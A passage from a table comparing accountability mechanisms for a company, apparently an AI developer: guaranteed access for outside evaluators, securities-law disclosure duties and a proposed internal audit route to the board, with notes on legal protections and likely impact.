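| Guaranteed access for outside evaluators (proposed) | A second opinion on the team's findings | None | None | Higher if evaluators can publish |
| Securities law | Companies must disclose important risks | None | For reports of securities fraud, once the company is listed | Higher if the company misled investors, little if it warned them |
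| Internal audit (proposed) | A direct route to the board | None | Some, if auditors are independent of management | Higher, because directors learn of it |
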